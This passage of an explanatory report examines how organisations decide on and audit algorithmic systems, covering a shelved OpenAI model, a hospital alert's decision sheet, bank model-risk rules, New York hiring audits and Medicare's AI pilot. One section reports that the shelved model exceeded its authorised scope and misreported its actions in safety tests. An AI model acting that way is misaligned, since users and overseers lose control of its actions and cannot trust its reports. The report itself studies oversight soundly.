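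Ministers had set a firm target for the national spread of grades. The model came close to meeting it but gave many individual students a grade that their teachers thought was wrong.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

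The tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. These faults are especially worrying together, because a user may not find out that the model has exceeded its instructions.

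OpenAI had a standard for release and full control of the launch, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained the failure. England had no agreed minimum for individual accuracy, and responsibility was split between the regulator that built the model and the ministers who had set its goal. This contrast supports agreeing on a standard in advance and giving a named person the power to enforce it.

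Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered, though. It is unclear whether OpenAI had fixed an exact pass mark before the tests. Stopping was also much easier for OpenAI, which could keep selling its existing models, than it was in England, where hundreds of thousands of students needed grades within days to take up university places.

An older decision shows more clearly how a rule can make a leader act on uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were almost certain that it was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts, so Hayden presented that conclusion with "low confidence". Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat. According to Hayden, Bush decided that low confidence made a strike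 too hard to justify under that policy. Delay carried little risk here too, since the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material.

### The case against thresholds

A threshold agreed in advance prevents people from deciding what counts as good enough after seeing the result, but it can also lead to bad decisions.

The company's monitoring plan calls for suspending the alert if it catches fewer than 70% of deteriorating patients over six months, but chance can move the measured rate across that threshold. About 100 patients deteriorate at Hospital B in six months. With that many patients, an alert with a true detection rate of 74% would fall below 70% in about 15% of six-month periods, and one with a true rate of 65% would pass in about 17% of them. On a single ward with ten deteriorating patients, an alert with a true rate of 74% would fail about one time in four.

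The company's threshold could force a hospital to suspend an alert that works well. Suppose the alert flags 74 of every 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and nurses respond in time to prevent half of those 74 deteriorations. The records would then show 37 flagged patients who deteriorated and 26 unflagged patients who did. The alert would seem to have caught only 59% of deteriorations, which is low enough to require suspension.

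The threshold may also be arbitrary. An alert that catches 69% of patients could be much better than the checks it supplements, while another that catches 75% could be worse, so the threshold should reflect what happens without the system. If a failed test can only delay a launch, staff also have a reason to test less or choose easier cases, which is another argument for independent testers.

A developer may still release a model that has crossed a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability defined in its safety policy. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the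 model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against misuse.

A threshold that triggers extra safeguards gives outsiders less assurance than one that blocks release, because the company also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Such a threshold can still be reasonable, since it lets people use a capable system while limiting the danger. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company that sets its own threshold can also lower it when a competitor releases a better system.

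These are good arguments against automatic rules based on one number. They are weaker against writing down in advance which results would lead to which actions, as long as the rule allows for small samples and leaders can depart from it openly.

### Looking decisive and avoiding blame

Better information may not help if a leader has reasons to ignore it. Toma and Bell suggest that some officials value launching a new programme for the sake of their careers, regardless of how many people it helps. A hospital executive may also gain more from announcing an AI system than from quietly cancelling one. Asking for another six months of data can look indecisive, particularly when other hospitals have already bought the product.

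Analysts who avoid numbers can also reinterpret their forecasts after the event to deflect criticism, as Friedman and colleagues describe. They cite General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 request for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan, in which he called the plan "the best prospect for success" without saying how likely success was. A supplier that says its alert "supports early detection" can reinterpret that claim in the same way.

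Fear of blame can also push leaders towards too much caution. If the alert misses a patient who then dies, the family may ask why the director trusted it, but nobody can identify a patient it would have saved had the director refused it. A director who wants to avoid criticism might therefore reject a useful system, or approve it and rely on a page of caveats to shift responsibility to the nurses.

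After the exam grading system failed, Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed "a mutant algorithm". By the end of August, the head of Ofqual had resigned and Johnson had removed the education department's most senior official, while the education secretary stayed. The people blamed for a system's failure do not always have the authority to stop it, which is a reason to name in advance who is responsible for the decision.

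A threshold set in advance can change these incentives. A director who stops the alert under a published rule is keeping a promise, which is easier to defend than changing their mind, while a director who ignores the rule has to explain why. This benefit is plausible, but none of the experiments above measured it.

### The decision sheet at Hospital B

Before the alert goes live, the director writes a one-page decision sheet. The hospital will keep running the alert silently on the other wards and measure its accuracy there, so that deteriorations nurses prevent aren't counted as false alarms. Those wards should admit about 4,500 patients in six months, of whom about 90 will deteriorate.

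| Result | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 72 or more of 90 (whole 95% interval above 70%) | Extend to a second ward | Medical director |
| Catches 55 to 71 | Keep it on one ward and collect more cases | Medical director |
| Catches 54 or fewer (whole interval below 70%) | Switch it off | Medical director |
| Nurses on the live ward reach fewer than half of flagged patients within 30 minutes | Pause until staffing improves | Head of nursing |
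| Any new critical fault | Switch it off the same day | Head of nursing |

If the number of deteriorations isn't 90, the statistician will apply the same interval rule to the actual number.

With this sheet, chance alone is very unlikely to end the trial of a decent alert. If the true rate is 74%, the hospital would switch the alert off less than 1% of the time, but would keep it to one ward nearly 90% of the time. If the true rate is only 60%, the hospital would switch it off just over half the time. The director accepts that risk because the alert is live on only one ward, where nurses still do every scheduled check. On a larger scale, the director would want a stricter rule for stopping.

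The head of nursing can suspend the alert without the director's permission, much as some banks let the staff who validate a model restrict its use. This matters because the director chose the alert and may find it hard to admit a mistake. To depart from the sheet, the director must give the hospital's board written reasons.

The chief executive wants to announce the alert as a success after three months. The director agrees to an announcement, but it will describe a trial and give the date when the hospital will decide.

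## What audits of models and algorithms have found

In the decision sheet, Hospital B commits to certain actions, but someone still has to check that staff carry them out. An auditor can usually establish whether an organisation followed its own process, such as whether it validated a model before using it. It is much harder to tell whether patients, customers or job applicants were better off as a result, and most published audits of models and algorithms don't assess this.

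### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have the longest record of checking models, because they have used them for decades to approve loans and measure risk. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand it, and have each one validated by people with no stake in its approval.

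The main principle in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. At Hospital B, the statistician earns the same fee whatever the result and knows how to test the alert, but the power to switch it off lies with the head of nursing, who couldn't have checked its calibration. The hospital has effective challenge only because the decision sheet requires a named person to take a specific action based on the statistician's result.

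Much of the guidance would suit an AI system. The regulators asked banks to test models with extreme inputs and in conditions "outside the range of ordinary expectations". They suggested giving decision makers a range of estimates to avoid false precision. They also warned that a model's users are unreliable critics, because users are less likely to object to a result that favours them.

### The London Whale

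Nine months later, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that favoured its users. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the London trader behind it the London Whale. The bank measured the portfolio's risk with "value at risk", the daily loss it expected to exceed on only 5 days in 100.

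In January 2012, the portfolio helped push the bank over its limit for value at risk. At the end of the month, the bank switched to a new model built within the same office. The office's figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the bank was back within its limit without selling anything.

According to the bank's own 2013 report on the losses, an independent group inside the bank reviewed the model and approved it, even though it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. The office had pressed the reviewers to finish, and the report concluded that this may have made them more willing to overlook such flaws. The spreadsheet also measured changes in rates incorrectly. It divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made markets look half as volatile as they were. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead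 of 10/105, or 9.5%.

Staff also had other warnings. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April. A separate risk measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that number as "garbage", and the portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The bank had also told the OCC by email that the new model would cut value at risk by 44%, but the OCC did not ask why.

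An auditor who asked only whether an independent group had approved the model would have recorded a pass. The reviewers were supposed to challenge the model but had too little influence over people who wanted a lower number. The model was only part of the reason for the loss, though, since managers could have acted on any of the other warnings.

Regulators could punish the bank, and in September 2013 it agreed to pay American and British authorities about $920 million. But one case can't show whether the 2011 guidance prevented losses elsewhere. The regulators based the guidance on supervisory and industry experience, and did not compare losses between banks that followed such practices and banks that did not.

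### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. The new guidance is shorter and much less demanding.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
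|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence, and the standing to get changes made |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand the model | "Adequate" documentation is helpful |
| Validation | By people independent of development and use, with a review of each model at least once a year | Rigour matters more than who reports to whom, and timing can vary |
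| If a bank ignores the guidance | Examiners could criticise it | Examiners will not criticise it for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it contains no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, describes the main elements as intact, with banks given more freedom in how they apply them.

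That freedom has a reasonable purpose, since documenting a trivial model as thoroughly as a bank's main credit model wastes validators' time. But a validator who wants to stop a popular model can no longer warn colleagues that examiners will criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. The new guidance also accepts that an urgent business need, which JPMorgan's traders would have claimed in January 2012, may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers limits on its use.

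The guidance still covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider these too new and fast-changing. It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that explains the score to a customer. The agencies leave each bank to choose its own controls for such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies will soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, though such a request does not create duties.

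### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to have their hiring software audited each year under Local Law 144. The law covers tools that score or rank people for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must check the tool for differences by sex and race, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign.

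For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules another conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit.

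Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. An employer with no published audit might have no tool to audit, might consider its tool exempt or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether its absence is lawful.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began. The law doesn't ban biased tools, but a published low ratio could help someone sue. Some employers may therefore prefer to risk a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors may leave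 out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and these exclusions removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous people.

The audits may not be comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

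The law did affect at least one deployment decision. A company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Applicants for those jobs may have faced equally biased human reviewers instead. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether discrimination has risen or fallen under the law.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, an audit by New York State's comptroller found that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the low number of complaints was not evidence that employers were complying. The department had also found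 only one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, where the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state's auditors had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because it had looked so little.

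The comptroller can publish criticism, but the city decides whether to impose penalties. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the city's department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state's auditors concluded that the department could do so but rarely did.

### Governments' own algorithms

The comptroller also audited state agencies' use of AI. Public Personnel Law's *New York state needs better oversight* (2025), a reposted article about that audit, says agencies had no specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness. One agency used voice-recognition software to confirm people's identities but had never tested its accuracy.

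Recommendations can take years to produce even partial changes. City & State (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, New York City had only partly carried out recommendations the comptroller made in 2023. The city had set up a steering committee and started assessing risks, but some assessments were still voluntary and it relied on agencies to report their own AI tools. At the state level, News From The States describes a change in June that narrowed the duty to report AI systems from "state entities" to "state agencies". It is unclear whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still have to report, so the inventory could get shorter even if the number of systems stays the same.

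In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and security. Three met all the requirements, while the other six had weaknesses including poor control over performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access. The Court mainly checked whether safeguards existed, so even the three algorithms that passed could have made poor decisions about individual citizens.

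In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems. More than half of these had no risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court reports to parliament and can embarrass a minister, but it can't order a ministry to switch a system off.

Britain's register had a similar gap. The government has required central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025. A missing record is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York, since the department may have no tool, have an exempt one, or be late in publishing the record. The committee can question officials and the government must reply, but a department faces no fine for leaving a tool out.

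### Medicare's AI pilot

The records on WISeR, a pilot run by America's Medicare insurance programme, show what a government agency knew about an AI deployment and what it did. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for 13 kinds of treatment that Medicare suspects are overused, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies use AI to review the requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the records and published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October.

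The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a payment. Medicare built in some protections: it requires a clinician to review every denial, pays nothing for denials that patients overturn on appeal, and reduces a company's pay if its quality score is low. But EFF found that this reduction is only 5% to 10%. A company that raised its denials by 20% and lost 10% of its pay would still earn about 8% more, as long as patients didn't appeal successfully.

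Medicare challenged four of the six companies in letters from the first three months. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company and state | Problem Medicare raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
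| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working two weeks after an extended deadline | None released |

About a month before the launch, according to EFF, Innovaccer warned Medicare that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because Medicare would not delay, the company said, it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Medicare could have postponed the launch but went ahead. Automatic approval protected patients from wrong denials, but it also meant that requests in Ohio were not yet being reviewed.

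The agency was firmer after the launch, when it demanded explanations and a corrective plan and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. These records are good evidence that someone was monitoring the process, but they contain much less about whether the decisions were right. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved, but some of those requests may have deserved refusal. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that once took about two weeks to complete. Doctors also described patients in pain. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

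In response to critics, Medicare says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay (quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). Clinicians in Texas often reversed the AI, which gives this some support but can't show that the remaining denials were correct. The rules also don't require a clinician to check the AI's approvals, so an AI that approved useless treatments could go unnoticed.

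Medicare could force a change by withholding pay, and patients could do so by appealing. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions, which Congress would have to pass. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but it stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress another chance to stop the pilot.

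### Lessons from financial audit

Financial auditors have spent much longer working out how to state what they have and haven't established. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, they offer two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that a report is correct in all important respects. This gives high confidence but not a guarantee. For *limited assurance*, they do less work, often mostly interviews and comparisons of figures, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the report is wrong.

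Suppose an auditor reviews Hospital B's statement that the alert caught 74 of 100 recorded deteriorations. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the statistician and check that the totals add up. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also trace a sample of patients back to their notes and rerun the analysis. Neither conclusion would cover deteriorations missing from the records, because the hospital's statement is only about recorded ones. A buyer who sees "independently assured" in a brochure should ask which claim the auditor examined and at which level of assurance.

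Audit reports used to be nearly identical from one company to the next, which made them easy to ignore. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have had to describe any *critical audit matters*, the issues that required their most challenging, subjective or complex judgments. A typical example is valuing a business based on forecasts of its future sales. Britain introduced a similar requirement in 2013. These disclosures are like a caveat printed beside a dashboard's main result.

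Investors don't seem to react much. Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect of the British change on audit fees, audit quality or how investors responded to reports. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, who also studied Britain, found that companies had already disclosed most of the risks elsewhere. The effect on companies is less clear. Reid and colleagues (2019) found signs that British companies' financial reporting improved without a significant rise in audit costs. In the United States, Burke and colleagues (2023) found that managers rewrote the notes in their accounts that the auditors had singled out, even though investors barely reacted.

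If that pattern holds for AI, naming a system's hardest judgments might do more to make its developer careful than to inform its buyers. It could also protect whoever wrote the warning from blame. In an experiment by Brasel and colleagues (2016), mock jurors were less likely to blame auditors for missing a misstatement when the audit report had flagged the area as a critical matter. A developer that lists every conceivable caveat may likewise be hoping to reduce its own blame.

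Audit firms have trouble measuring the benefits of their own AI. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including ones that use AI. The firms had procedures for checking tools before staff used them and tracked how often they were used, but none formally monitored whether the tools made audits better. The Council can inspect firms and punish bad audits, but in this review it described good practice and didn't order the firms to measure results.

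Frequent use doesn't show that a tool is helping. An auditor might run a program on every set of accounts and learn nothing from it, and a nurse might acknowledge every alert without visiting a patient.

### An audit at Hospital B

Three months after the alert goes live on one ward, the hospital's board sends in its internal auditor. The auditor reports to the board and not to the medical director, who chose the alert.

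| What the auditor checked | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Is the version on the ward the one that the statistician tested? | Yes |
| Did the head of nursing decide on hot-weather staffing by May? | Yes |
| Has anyone resolved the caveat about missed deteriorations? | No. It had an owner but no deadline |
| Do nurses reach at least half of flagged patients within 30 minutes? | The ward's log says 22 of 27. Times in the patients' records show 15 of 27 |

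Nurses had been filling in the log from memory at the end of their shifts, which an auditor who checked only that the log was complete would have missed. The corrected figure of 56% is still above the level at which the head of nursing must pause the alert, but with only 27 alerts, the true rate could be from about 37% to 72%.

The board also asks whether patients on the ward are doing better. The auditor can't tell, and nobody will be able to when the six months are up, because the ward normally has only about ten deteriorations in that time. Even if the alert halved that number, a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 15 without the alert. Across ten such wards, a fall from 100 to 50 would almost never happen by chance, but the hospitals would still need similar wards without the alert to rule out other causes.

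The board gives the statistician a month to report on the missed deteriorations and tells the ward to take response times from the patients' records. It also asks the director to find other hospitals that will pool their results, which the contract with the company allows.
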